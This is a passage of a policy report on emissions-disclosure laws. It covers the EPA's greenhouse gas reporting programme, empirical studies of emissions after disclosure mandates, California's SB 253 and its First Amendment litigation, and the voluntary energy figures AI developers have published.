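Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA could impose penalties of up to $37,500 a day for failing to report, failing to keep records or falsifying a report. It apparently imposed none for more than a decade. In March 2023 the EPA (2023) announced settlements with three companies that had failed to report their imports of hydrofluorocarbons, which are refrigerants and powerful greenhouse gases. Artsen Chemical America paid $247,601, Harp USA $275,000 and the IGas Companies $382,473. The largest settlement equals only about ten days of penalties at the maximum rate, and none of the three cases concerned a factory that had misreported its own emissions. In January 2025 the EPA (2025) approved a pilot scheme for settling importers' reporting breaches more quickly.

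Eight months later the agency proposed to end most of the programme. Its *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* would remove the duty to report from 46 of the 47 categories of emitter and supplier, and suspend most oil and gas reporting until the 2034 reporting year, when a federal charge on methane is due to start. The EPA argued that since 2011 it had not used most of the information to carry out the Clean Air Act. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law at Columbia University replied that the programme was never meant only to inform the agency's own decisions. Still, the EPA's argument shows that a reporting law is vulnerable if officials do not use the information they collect.

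In February 2026 EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved that year's reporting deadline from 31 March to 30 October. The agency said it would finalise the repeal by then (Chemnick, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, 2026). In July the repeal was still only a proposal, according to *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (Barrett, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026).

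Industry groups have lobbied for different changes to federal greenhouse gas reporting. The National Association of Manufacturers asked for the reporting deadline to be delayed, as it says in *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future*. According to Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, the oil and gas industry wanted weaker methane reporting but tried to save the federal system, which it relies on. Several states may also fill the gap in federal reporting with their own rules. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, advises companies to stay ready for both federal and state reporting.

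### What happened when the figures became public

Emissions can fall after a law takes effect for other reasons, such as a recession or cheap gas. Researchers therefore compare the change at facilities under the law with the change at similar facilities outside it. If emissions fell by 10% in the first group and 2% in the second, they would attribute a fall of about 8 percentage points to the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that emissions in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the law.

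Tomar compared American facilities with Canadian ones from 2010 to 2013, leaving out power plants, which already had detailed reporting duties. The Canadian facilities had been reporting publicly since 2004. American facilities measured their emissions from 2010, but the EPA did not publish any figures until January 2012, so the data cover the periods before and after publication. Once the figures were public, emissions at American facilities fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones.

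Tomar found that the cuts were concentrated in industries that cannot easily move, such as cement and glass, which makes it less likely that companies achieved them by moving production abroad. Capital spending also rose at American firms, which suggests that they bought better equipment. The evidence that they emitted less per unit of output is weaker. Tomar had no production figures and used other pollutants as a stand-in for output, and the 7% improvement was no longer statistically significant with the full set of controls.

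The most interesting result for AI law comes from the two years when only the EPA saw the data. Measuring emissions and reporting them privately had no significant effect on emissions, with a plausible range from a 3% cut to an 11% rise. To get emissions for 2008 and 2009, Tomar worked from the carbon monoxide that factories had already reported, since a fuel burned under the same conditions gives off carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide in a constant ratio. These estimates are rough. They explained only 42% of the variation in real figures when Tomar tested them, so the study could have missed a small early effect. Still, the result suggests that the energy figures under the EU AI Act may have little effect, because developers hand them over only if the AI Office asks.

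Results for whole firms are less encouraging. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that firms under the American programme improved their emissions relative to business activity more than unaffected firms did, but not their absolute emissions. A company that becomes more efficient can still emit as much as before if it also grows.

### Cuts at reporting plants, increases at others

Power plants allow a different comparison because federal emissions data predate the programme and include plants too small to report under it. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, followed 2,055 plants between 2004 and 2018. Carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour fell by 7% at plants in the programme relative to the others, with estimates ranging from about 4% to 10% depending on the method. Because the programme mostly made existing information easier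 to find, publicity alone may have had an effect.

Fuel switching is a rival explanation. Natural gas became cheap in these years, and coal and oil plants in the programme were much more likely to switch fuels than those outside it. Yang and colleagues respond that the 25,000-tonne threshold is arbitrary, so a coal plant just above it should be no more likely to switch than one just below. This argument would be strong if they had compared only plants near the threshold, but they compared plants of all sizes, and a large plant may have had more reason to switch whether or not it had to report.

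Their more troubling finding is that at companies that owned both kinds of plant, emissions per megawatt-hour rose by 25% to 56% at the unreported plants, and there was no significant fall across each company as a whole. Yang and colleagues conclude that owners moved emissions to places where the public would not see them. They kept the finding in the later version for the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, writing that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level".

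If the findings are right, the law improved the reported numbers but did little for the climate. However, the percentages rest on limited evidence. About 93% of the yearly company records in the sample came from companies that owned at least one reporting plant, leaving only about 50 records from other companies for comparison.

The tonnage is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Multiplying the average output in the sample by the average emission rate gives about 1.2 million tonnes a year for a typical plant, and 7% of that is about 85,000 tonnes. An unreported plant should emit less than 25,000 tonnes. A company would need several of them, all emitting almost nothing beforehand, to absorb the cut from one large plant. Some shifting probably happened, since a company that dislikes publicity has a reason to try it, but it seems unlikely that shifting cancelled the whole saving.

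A cross-country study by Tan, Luo and Su, presented as a conference abstract in 2026, found that reporting mandates reduced Scope 3 emissions as well as Scopes 1 and 2. This is evidence against companies merely shifting emissions to their suppliers. The study did not test whether companies move emissions between their own sites.

### The British rule of 2013

Since October 2013, British companies listed on major exchanges have had to report their total Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in their annual reports. They must also give a ratio of emissions to some measure of activity, such as sales, so that readers can tell whether emissions fell because the company became cleaner or because it shrank. Companies are asked to use "robust and accepted methods" but can choose which. The board approves the report, the company's auditor reviews it, and directors who are reckless about compliance face fines.

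*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these British companies with 104 listed companies elsewhere in Europe from 2009 to 2018. Factories in both groups already belonged to the EU's carbon market, which publishes independently verified emissions figures for each site, so the study did not have to rely on the new annual reports. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

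This result is surprising because anyone could already have looked up each factory's emissions and added them together. The British rule required companies to report the total to their shareholders. Downar and colleagues also found that companies with many sites, spread across countries and industries, cut emissions less than simpler ones.

The sample of 24 companies is small. The study also counts only Scope 1 emissions, so a factory that shut its own generator and bought electricity from the grid would appear to have cut its emissions, even if the grid's power was just as dirty. The data cover only factories in the European carbon market, so Downar and colleagues could not rule out that companies shifted production elsewhere.

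### Why publishing a number might change it

Tomar's preferred explanation is that managers compare their factories with their rivals' and learn that they are doing badly. The best evidence comes from timing. In 2012, managers could look up other factories' emissions for 2010, but the EPA had not yet released the 2011 data. Factories that looked dirty beside their local rivals in the 2010 data made larger cuts in 2012, while their standing in the 2011 data did not predict the cuts. If dirty factories had been catching up anyway, the 2011 data should have predicted the cuts better than the 2010 data. Factories also cut more if their owners regularly looked up other companies' financial filings.

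This kind of comparison requires detail that a manager can use, such as how much fuel a rival cement works burns per tonne of cement. The total emissions of the conglomerate that owns the works would not help.

Investors need emissions totals for whole companies, because they buy shares in companies rather than in individual facilities. Tomar spent 50 to 100 hours working out which companies ultimately owned the American facilities, and few shareholders would do the same. None of the 766 letters to the EPA came from investors. When the data came out, the share prices of high-emitting companies did no worse than those of their lower-emitting rivals. The British rule and California's SB 253 both give investors company totals.

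The two American studies give conflicting evidence about investors. Yang and colleagues found larger cuts at plants whose owners were in the S&P 500 index of large listed companies, while Tomar found them at facilities whose owners were not listed. In a summary for Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, Tomar accepts that other researchers' results are consistent with investor scrutiny. Investor pressure therefore seems more plausible as an explanation for cuts under the British rule than under the American one.

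Companies may also cut emissions because they expect a stricter law and hope to soften or prevent it. Tomar found that the cuts were about 5% larger in states whose senators had supported climate bills, but found no such pattern for members of the House of Representatives. Those states also differ from others in many ways, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The explanation also applies only if companies believe a stricter law might pass.

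All these explanations depend on companies publishing figures in a common unit. Downar and colleagues point out that companies' performance on labour practices, for example, is hard to compare or verify because there is no agreed way to measure it. Carbon dioxide emissions can be compared across factories and years because a tonne is the same everywhere. Repeated reporting also matters, because a company has little to gain from improving if it never has to publish a second figure.

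### What this means for a single report on a new model

A factory that reports high emissions one year can replace a boiler before the next report, but a training run is over by the time its developer can report the final energy figure, so the report can only affect later models. American factories knew from 2009 that their figures would become public, yet Tomar found no significant cut in emissions before publication. This suggests that developers may not save energy in advance just because they will have to publish.

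An effect as small as those in the emissions studies would also be very hard to detect. The energy used by the largest training run has grown about threefold a year, so an 8% saving would turn a threefold increase into a 2.8-fold one. Energy per operation, which resembles the ratio in the British rule, would fall by nearly 30% a year as chips improved, with or without a law. Researchers would also have only a few large developers to study, most of them subject to the same rules. Tomar had thousands of factories to study and a neighbouring country for comparison.

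A developer that releases several models a year produces a series of reports, and rivals could learn from them if every developer published its energy use under the same definition. The emissions studies support such a rule much better than one that only requires filing reports with a regulator, who may never read them. However, the studies measure slow pressure on companies, not whether officials receive a warning in time to act. The EPA published its 2010 figures a year after 2010 ended. That delay does little harm for a factory, but if an evaluation shows that a model could help someone build a weapon, officials need the result before the developer releases the model.

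## California's corporate emissions law and its first reports from AI companies

California's SB 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, requires large companies to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions every year. It resembles the British rule of 2013 but also covers unlisted companies, and it applies to the largest American AI developers. The first reports were due on 10 November 2026. The day before, a federal appeals court let those reports go ahead but found that other parts of California's scheme probably violate companies' right to free speech.

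### Who must report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 253 in October 2023 together with SB 261, which requires companies to describe the financial risks they face from climate change. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 253, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). He later wrote SB 53, California's AI safety law.

SB 253 applies to American legal entities that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in total annual revenue, according to Goldberg Segalla's *California's Corporate Climate Disclosure Laws Survive Renewed Preliminary Injunction Attempt*. The revenue can come from anywhere, so a company with few Californian customers may still have to report. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) puts the number of companies at about 2,500, including the big AI companies. The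 court estimated about 1,971, according to The Dispute Index.

Because the law applies to companies rather than products, it treats foreign developers quite differently than the EU AI Act does. France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek would have to report only if an American subsidiary passed the revenue threshold by itself, no matter how many Californians used their models.

Each report covers the previous fiscal year and follows the GHG Protocol. Companies report Scope 1 emissions (their own) and Scope 2 emissions (from the energy they buy) from 2026, and the law would have added Scope 3 emissions (from the rest of the supply chain and product use) from 2027. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air quality regulator, first set a deadline of 30 June 2026. It moved the deadline to 10 August, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial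 Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025), and later to 10 November. A developer that started a training run in January 2025 could therefore wait 22 months before publishing anything that included the run's emissions.

SB 253 lets CARB fine a company up to $500,000 a year. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.05% of revenue, a sixtieth of the 3% that the AI Act allows. The cap does not rise with revenue, so the fine matters least to the biggest companies.

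### Assurance, and a lenient first year

SB 253 also requires companies to get assurance from an independent provider, which neither the AI Act's energy duty nor the EU's data centre database requires. For limited assurance, the lower of two levels, the provider mostly questions staff, looks for implausible figures and repeats some of the calculations, then states that it found no sign of a material error. For reasonable assurance, the provider also tests the company's record-keeping and traces a sample of entries back to bills and meters. It then gives an opinion that the figure is right in all material respects, much as an auditor does for a company's accounts.

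Suppose an AI company's utilities billed it for 1,000 GWh and it counted only 600. Limited assurance should catch the error, because comparing the total with the bills would reveal it. It might miss a leased data centre that the company controls but has wrongly treated as somebody else's. To find that mistake, the assurance provider would probably have to read the leases, which it is more likely to do under the more thorough standard, reasonable assurance.

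As enacted, the law requires limited assurance for Scopes 1 and 2 from 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030, when Scope 3 figures would also need limited assurance. CARB has since relaxed the requirements for the first reports. In December 2024 it announced that companies could base them on data they already had or were already collecting, and that it would not penalise incomplete reports if companies made a good-faith effort to keep the relevant records. In late 2025 it dropped the assurance requirement for the 2026 reports and said that a company that had not been collecting emissions data when the 2024 notice came out could send a signed statement saying so instead of a report.

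These terms make sense for a manufacturer that has never counted its emissions and needs time to set up a system, but less obviously for a company whose main physical input is electricity, since its utilities and cloud suppliers bill it every month. SB 253 applies the same terms to both, so its first year is a poor test of how well assurance works.

### What AI companies had published by the deadline

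Marketplace reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and some large data centre companies had never published a carbon report before November 2026. Its story appeared six days after the deadline and gives no figures from any new report. A search of news coverage also found no filing by OpenAI or Anthropic, so their reported emissions, accounting methods and any assurance they obtained remain unknown.

Both companies may still have met the deadline. A company may have filed without any journalist noticing, or it may have sent CARB the statement that the first-year rules allow. Sending the statement would be legal, but it would disappoint supporters who hoped the law would reveal the emissions of companies that had disclosed nothing.

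Google and Microsoft already published company-wide emissions, so the deadline changed less for them. SB 253 does not require a separate figure for AI, and Eric Masanet, who studies data centres at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that "there's no line item for AI" in most or any of the technology industry's sustainability reports.

### What a company total hides

The hypothetical 240 GWh training run from the first section causes 120,000 tonnes of emissions on a grid that emits 0.5 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. If the developer reports 400,000 tonnes of location-based Scope 2 emissions for that year, a reader cannot tell whether training caused 120,000 tonnes of the total or most of it. The difference matters because a developer can decide not to train another large model, but the energy it uses to answer queries depends mostly on how many people use the product.

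Suppose the total then doubles to 800,000 tonnes. The developer may have trained a bigger model or gained users. It may also have moved work from rented chips to its own data centre, which would raise its reported emissions without any increase in the carbon dioxide released.

Emissions from the electricity that powers rented chips normally count as the developer's Scope 3, while those from electricity for equipment it controls count as Scope 2. If a developer runs its own servers in a rented hall, the emissions from their electricity will usually be Scope 2. Long leases of whole data centres are harder to classify, and the answer can depend on the contract and on which definition of control the company has chosen. OpenAI has trained models on Microsoft's computers, and Anthropic on Amazon's and Google's. Emissions from much of the energy their models have used could therefore be missing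 from their Scope 1 and 2 totals.

The California reports would still include emissions from rented data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all large enough to be covered, and each must count the electricity it buys for its data centres, including those it rents to others. But the reports would not show which developer used the electricity. Scope 3 reports would have partly restored that link by requiring the developer to count the emissions the cloud company produced on its behalf, although probably in a broad category such as purchased goods and services, which would combine training with unrelated purchases such as office furniture.

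A developer can easily lower its reported figure by renting chips, because a different contract can move the same chips in the same building into another company's total. This is simpler than the shifting that some researchers suspect among American power plants, which requires moving production. Clean-energy contracts can also reduce a developer's market-based figure to zero.

Mary Nichols, a former chair of CARB, told Marketplace she hoped that companies would be "pressured into cleaning up" once the data were public. A single company total is a weak tool for putting that pressure on an AI developer. Critics could compare it with last year's total or a rival's, but differences in renting would often outweigh differences in efficiency.

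### The First Amendment challenge

Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Farm Bureau Federation, sued to block both laws in 2024 (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). They made three constitutional claims: that the laws compelled speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act, and burdened commerce between states (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). Judge Otis Wright dismissed claims that federal law overrode California's and that the state was regulating beyond its borders, according to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*. That left compelled speech as the main issue.

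The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and courts have long held that this freedom includes the freedom not to speak. The government still requires companies to disclose many things, such as the ingredients in food and the interest rate on a loan. Courts use three main tests to review disclosure rules. How strict the review is depends largely on whether the speech is commercial, which in its narrowest sense means speech that proposes a sale.

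| Test | Where courts apply it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer*, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements | Factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to a state interest, without an undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech in general | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, without burdening much more speech than it needs to |
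| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech that is not commercial | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, with no less restrictive way to achieve it |

States usually lose under strict scrutiny, so the choice of test often decides the case. In 2024, for example, the same appeals court applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It found the law's reporting provisions likely unconstitutional.

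California argued that emissions reports were commercial speech because investors use them, and that they served three interests by giving investors accurate information, helping to reduce emissions and preventing misleading environmental claims. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025), the challengers replied that investor "curiosity" could not justify compelled speech, that nothing showed the laws would meaningfully cut emissions, and that the state had no proof of widespread deception. In a heading of its *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also accused the Legislature of openly using compelled speech to "shame and pressure" corporations. The challengers were therefore objecting to the same public pressure that Nichols hopes will make companies clean up.

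Wright refused to block either law in August 2025, calling the emissions disclosures "purely factual and uncontroversial". In November the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suspended SB 261 without giving reasons while it considered the appeal. The challengers then withdrew their request for the Supreme Court to intervene, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*.

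### Why Scope 1 and 2 reports survived

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote the majority opinion of 9 November 2026, and Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the main passages. The majority described the Scope 1 and 2 reports as "factual information on emissions generated through the reporting entities' own operations". It treated them as commercial speech because they relate to companies' dealings with investors, and compared them to product warnings for capital markets, since high emissions may indicate lower returns. Companies did not have to accept blame, attach moral significance to their emissions or endorse the state's climate policy.

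An emissions report does not propose a sale, so comparing it to a warning label stretches the idea of commercial speech somewhat. The law also covers private companies. The challengers argued that California should have limited it to public companies or produced its own emissions estimates, but the majority rejected both arguments. Private companies also raise capital, so limiting the law to public ones would have left some investors without the information.

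The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the easier *Zauderer* test was available. It accepted the first two of California's interests and rejected the third. According to Morrison Foerster, California had pointed to companies that lobbied against climate laws while using green branding. The court replied that this was not inherently misleading, and that there was no evidence that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people.

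The majority credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. Those percentages match the American and British findings in the previous section, but only the British study, which was small, tested a duty to report company totals, as SB 253 requires. The evidence was enough for intermediate scrutiny, which does not require scientific proof, but the ruling does not confirm that SB 253 will cut emissions by 8%.

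### Why Scope 3 and climate-risk reports did not

The majority held that Scope 3 reports concern the diffuse conduct of third parties and are too loosely connected to a company's own operations and dealings with investors to count as commercial speech. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that neither of the interests that had justified the Scope 1 and 2 requirements justified this one.

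A company rarely has its suppliers' emissions data, so it must either collect figures from them or estimate, for instance by applying an industry average to its spending. Morrison Foerster report that the court found neither method accurate enough to justify requiring disclosure when the state could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. The court also considered the connection between these emissions and an investor's risk too remote. SB 253 protects companies from fines for good-faith errors in Scope 3 figures, so legislators evidently expected the figures to be rough. That protection makes the duty fairer but doesn't make the figures more useful to an investor.

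The possibility that California could estimate emissions itself helped defeat the law's Scope 3 requirement, because under strict scrutiny, a law fails if the state could have reached its goal with less interference. The same possibility did not defeat the Scope 1 and 2 requirements, because a less demanding test applied to them.

California had also submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces Scope 3 emissions. The 2026 conference abstract by Tan, Luo and Su, which found such reductions under reporting mandates, would have been relevant, but both sides had finished their appeal briefs by November 2025. The state could offer such evidence when the case returns to the trial court, although it would not address the objection about accuracy.

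The line between Scopes 2 and 3 is less natural than the opinion's language suggests. Scope 2 emissions also come from third parties, the power stations that supply the grid, but they seem closer to a company's own operations because the company chooses how much electricity to buy and has bills for it. An AI developer that rents chips likewise chooses how much computing to buy and has invoices for it. Its emissions from rented training therefore look more like Scope 2 than like the diffuse supply-chain emissions that worried the court. The accounting standard nevertheless puts them in Scope 3, and the court blocked the whole Scope 3 requirement. A narrower law that required companies to report only the electricity used for the computing they rent would be more likely to survive a challenge under this reasoning, particularly if cloud companies had to supply the figures.

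SB 261 applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and required a report every two years, with fines of up to $50,000 a year. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented the challengers, describes the required contents as pages of narrative statements, speculative risk analyses and policy views. The majority largely agreed, saying that companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should influence their business. It called this a "speculative and contested policy question", according to WilmerHale.

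The majority again applied strict scrutiny and found that California had options that would restrict speech less. The state could offer incentives for voluntary disclosure to inform investors, and it could regulate emissions directly to reduce them. Many companies would find an emissions limit far more burdensome than writing a report, but a limit would not compel them to speak, which is what the First Amendment protects them from.

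### What the reasoning protects from compulsion

On this reasoning, a state can most easily require a company to report past facts about its own operations that matter to the people it does business with. A figure can still be factual if the company had to calculate it. The majority treated Scope 2 emissions as factual, even though they are usually a meter reading multiplied by a grid factor and, as the Llama example showed, honest accountants can arrive at totals that differ by a fifth or more.

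Protection is stronger for statements about what other companies do, especially if the reporting company would have to rely on estimates. It is also stronger for predictions about uncertain events, such as whether a carbon tax will hurt profits, and for judgments about what a company ought to do. A requirement to accept blame or endorse the state's view would presumably be the hardest to defend, since the majority stressed that Scope 1 and 2 reporting requires neither. A state could still compel any of these statements, but only if the requirement satisfied strict scrutiny.

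The majority distinguished past operational data from forecasts about politics, litigation and reputation, but some disclosures would be hard to classify. A company that reports what its new data centre will emit next year is making a forecast, but one about its own equipment and based on good engineering data. A figure for past emissions can also rest on a disputed assumption, such as whether a clean-energy certificate should count.

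The ruling concerns only whether California may enforce the laws while the lawsuit continues, so the trial court could still reach a different result after hearing the full evidence. That court must also decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable (whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in force without it). If it is not severable, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could become unenforceable too. California courts generally ask whether the remaining text makes sense, whether it can work by itself and whether the Legislature would have enacted it alone. SB 253 seems likely to pass at least the first two tests, since the Scope 1 and 2 requirements have their own start date and companies had to report under them in 2026 without any Scope 3 figures.

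The parties had until about 23 November to ask a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal, and the Supreme Court could also take the case. Morrison Foerster adds that the Legislature may try again with a similar law in 2027.

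## What AI developers have published by choice

No law described so far requires an AI developer to tell the public how much energy a named model uses. Some developers have published figures anyway, choosing for themselves what to measure and how. The best-known figures are for a single prompt, the question or instruction a user types. OpenAI, Mistral and Google each released one in the summer of 2025.

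### Three figures from one summer

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours (Wh). He did not explain how OpenAI had calculated this or which models it covered. In July the French developer Mistral published a life-cycle study of its model Mistral Large 2, prepared with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency. In August Google reported in a technical paper that the median text prompt to Gemini, its AI assistant, used 0.24 Wh.

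| | OpenAI | Mistral | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | An "average" query | A 400-token answer, and the model's total footprint | The median text prompt |
| Figure | 0.34 Wh | 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide per answer, 20,400 tonnes in total | 0.24 Wh, or 0.03 grams |
| Equipment counted | Not stated | Servers, including their manufacture | AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines, cooling and power losses |
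| Training | Not stated | In the total, but not in the figure per answer | Left out |
| Outside review | None | Two other consultancies | None |

Google was fairly strict about which equipment it counted in its 0.24 Wh figure. Its paper also gives a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which counts only the active AI chips, so Google could have published a number less than half as large. It was more generous to itself on emissions, because it took credit for its clean-energy contracts. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) lists an average American grid intensity of 0.384 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, using 0.24 Wh would cause 0.09 grams of emissions, three times the published figure.

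Mistral's figure per answer is 38 times Google's, but the two can't be compared directly because Mistral fixed the length of the answer and Google did not say how long its median exchange was. Mistral's study is the only one of the three to include training. However, its 20,400 tonnes combine training with 18 months of use, and it gives no electricity total, so a reader cannot work out how much electricity the training run used.

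Leaving out training can change the result a great deal. Suppose a developer uses 240 gigawatt-hours (GWh) to train a model, as in the first section's example, and the model answers a billion prompts a day for a year before a newer one replaces it:

240 GWh ÷ 365 billion prompts = 0.66 Wh per prompt

Adding 0.66 Wh for training to Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt would give 0.90 Wh, nearly four times as much. With ten billion prompts a day, training would add only 0.07 Wh per prompt. To include training, a developer would therefore have to estimate how much people will use the model, and readers would need the traffic figures to check the result.

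### Why a typical prompt misleads a large customer

A university or government department might estimate its electricity use from AI by multiplying one of these figures by the number of prompts its staff send. Garland and Heneghan, of Griffith University in Australia, built a computer model to find out how inaccurate that estimate would be. They simulated six kinds of request, from ordinary chat to deep problem solving, on four plausible designs of large model. For each request, they estimated how long the chips would take to process the text, then multiplied that time by the servers' power and added overheads.

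The median request in the simulation used 0.297 Wh, between Google's figure and OpenAI's. The mean was higher, at 0.797 Wh, because a few requests used much more electricity than the rest. An average deep problem-solving request used 5.5 Wh, about 20 times as much as an average chat request, and the most demanding 10% of requests accounted for 58% of the electricity. Total use depends on the mean, so 100 requests would use about 80 Wh, not the 30 Wh calculated from the median.

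AI agents cause a second error, since an agent may call the model many times to carry out one visible instruction. Garland and Heneghan combined both errors for a university with 20,000 students:

| | Use in 2026 | Heavy use of agents in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that people send in a year | 17.2 million | 64.6 million |
| Prompts × 0.297 Wh | 5.1 MWh | 19.2 MWh |
| Simulated total | 17.3 MWh | 287.4 MWh |
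| Underestimate | 3.4 times | 15 times |

These factors are uncertain because nobody outside the AI companies knows the true mix of requests, so Garland and Heneghan had to assume it. In the university simulations, they let deep problem solving vary between 2% and 10% of requests. At 5.5 Wh each, these requests would add between 0.11 and 0.55 Wh to the mean energy per request. Their range for the 2026 total is 3.1 to 47.1 MWh. They tested the hardware part of the simulation against published speed measurements, and it came within a factor of two in 12 of 13 cases, but this did not test the assumed mix of requests.

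The direction of the error is much more certain than its size. When a minority of requests uses far more energy than the rest, the mean must be well above the median. Google presumably has the data to publish both figures.

### Disclosure since 2010

Energy figures for whole models have become rarer. *Misinformation by Omission* examines 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. It distinguishes developers who reported energy use or emissions from those who released only details, such as training compute or model weights, that outsiders could use to estimate them. No developer reported energy use or emissions before 2019. The share of notable models with reported figures peaked at 10% in 2022, then fell as companies became more secretive about commercial models. By the first quarter of 2025, most notable models came with neither kind of information.

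Counting models understates the lack of disclosure, because people mostly use models whose developers publish no environmental data. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, publishes its traffic. Among its 20 most used models in May 2025, 84% of the text went through models with no environmental disclosure and 2% through Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the only one whose developer had reported a figure directly. Most ChatGPT users never go through OpenRouter, so the share of all AI use without disclosure may have been higher.

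*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found a similar decline in overall openness. The Index grades AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, including the energy, carbon and water used in a model's final training run. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just over 40 in 2025. Some of that fall comes from new questions and newly graded companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But six companies graded in both 2024 and 2025 lost between 2 and 37 points each.

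Mistral lost the most, even though it had just published the fullest footprint of the three developers above. That footprint covered Mistral Large 2, but Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) graded Mistral Medium 3. A developer that voluntarily publishes a study of one model has no duty to do the same for the next.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that training had used 570 to 760 MWh and caused between 2 and 300 tonnes of emissions. The 150-fold range for emissions probably reflects the choice between location-based and market-based counting. In 2025 the company disclosed neither energy nor emissions.

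Companies disclose more about safety tests than about energy use. Wan and colleagues found that most publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, though often without enough detail for others to repeat them.

### OpenAI and Anthropic before their share sales

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Neither had disclosed its emissions, made a net-zero pledge or published a sustainability report, according to the Bloomberg story *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026). OpenAI had published how much energy one query used, but not how much the company used in total. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all set net-zero goals and reported their emissions.

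Anthropic and OpenAI responded to Bloomberg by describing their preparations for California's SB 253. Anthropic was working with the carbon-accounting firm Watershed to measure its footprint, OpenAI was coordinating with its data centre partners, and both were recruiting people to do the reporting. The legal deadline seems to have prompted them to prepare for disclosure, which years of voluntary reporting by other technology companies had not done.

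Investors had given them little reason to act sooner. Funds with environmental or social themes took in about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025. SpaceX, which owns xAI, barely mentioned environmental concerns when it sold shares in 2026, and the sale does not appear to have suffered. Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale, asked what incentive a company would have to discuss a climate risk if neither the law nor its shareholders required it.

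Little had changed by late November. *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026) reported that Anthropic was relying on gas to power its upcoming data centres and not saying much about the effect on the climate.

### Three reasons for withholding figures

Neither company's reply to Bloomberg explained why it had published nothing, so the arguments for withholding energy figures have to come from others.

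Industry groups invoked trade secrecy against the EU's data centre database and California's AB 222. What developers already publish about openly released models weakens that objection. Google reports that training its open Gemma models caused about 1,250 tonnes of emissions, and *Misinformation by Omission* cites a figure of 3,500 MWh for training Meta's Llama 4 Scout. These companies had less to protect, though, because anyone can download an open model and count its parameters. A rival could learn more from the training energy of a closed model such as Gemini, so the objection is stronger there, but a company-wide total reveals too little about any one model to justify withholding it as a trade secret.

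Another argument is that no agreed method exists. Maura Hodge of the accounting firm KPMG told Bloomberg that "there's not a standardized way to measure those emissions yet", in a discussion of how to allocate emissions from training a model and making the hardware. She is right, but a developer can still choose a method and describe it, as the Apertus team did for training and Google did for prompts. For company-wide emissions, the GHG Protocol has provided a standard method for years. Developers can also divide emissions between customers. Garland and Heneghan point out that Google Cloud gives business customers an estimate for their own use of Gemini, while Microsoft's emissions dashboard for its office software leaves out Copilot, the AI assistant built into it.

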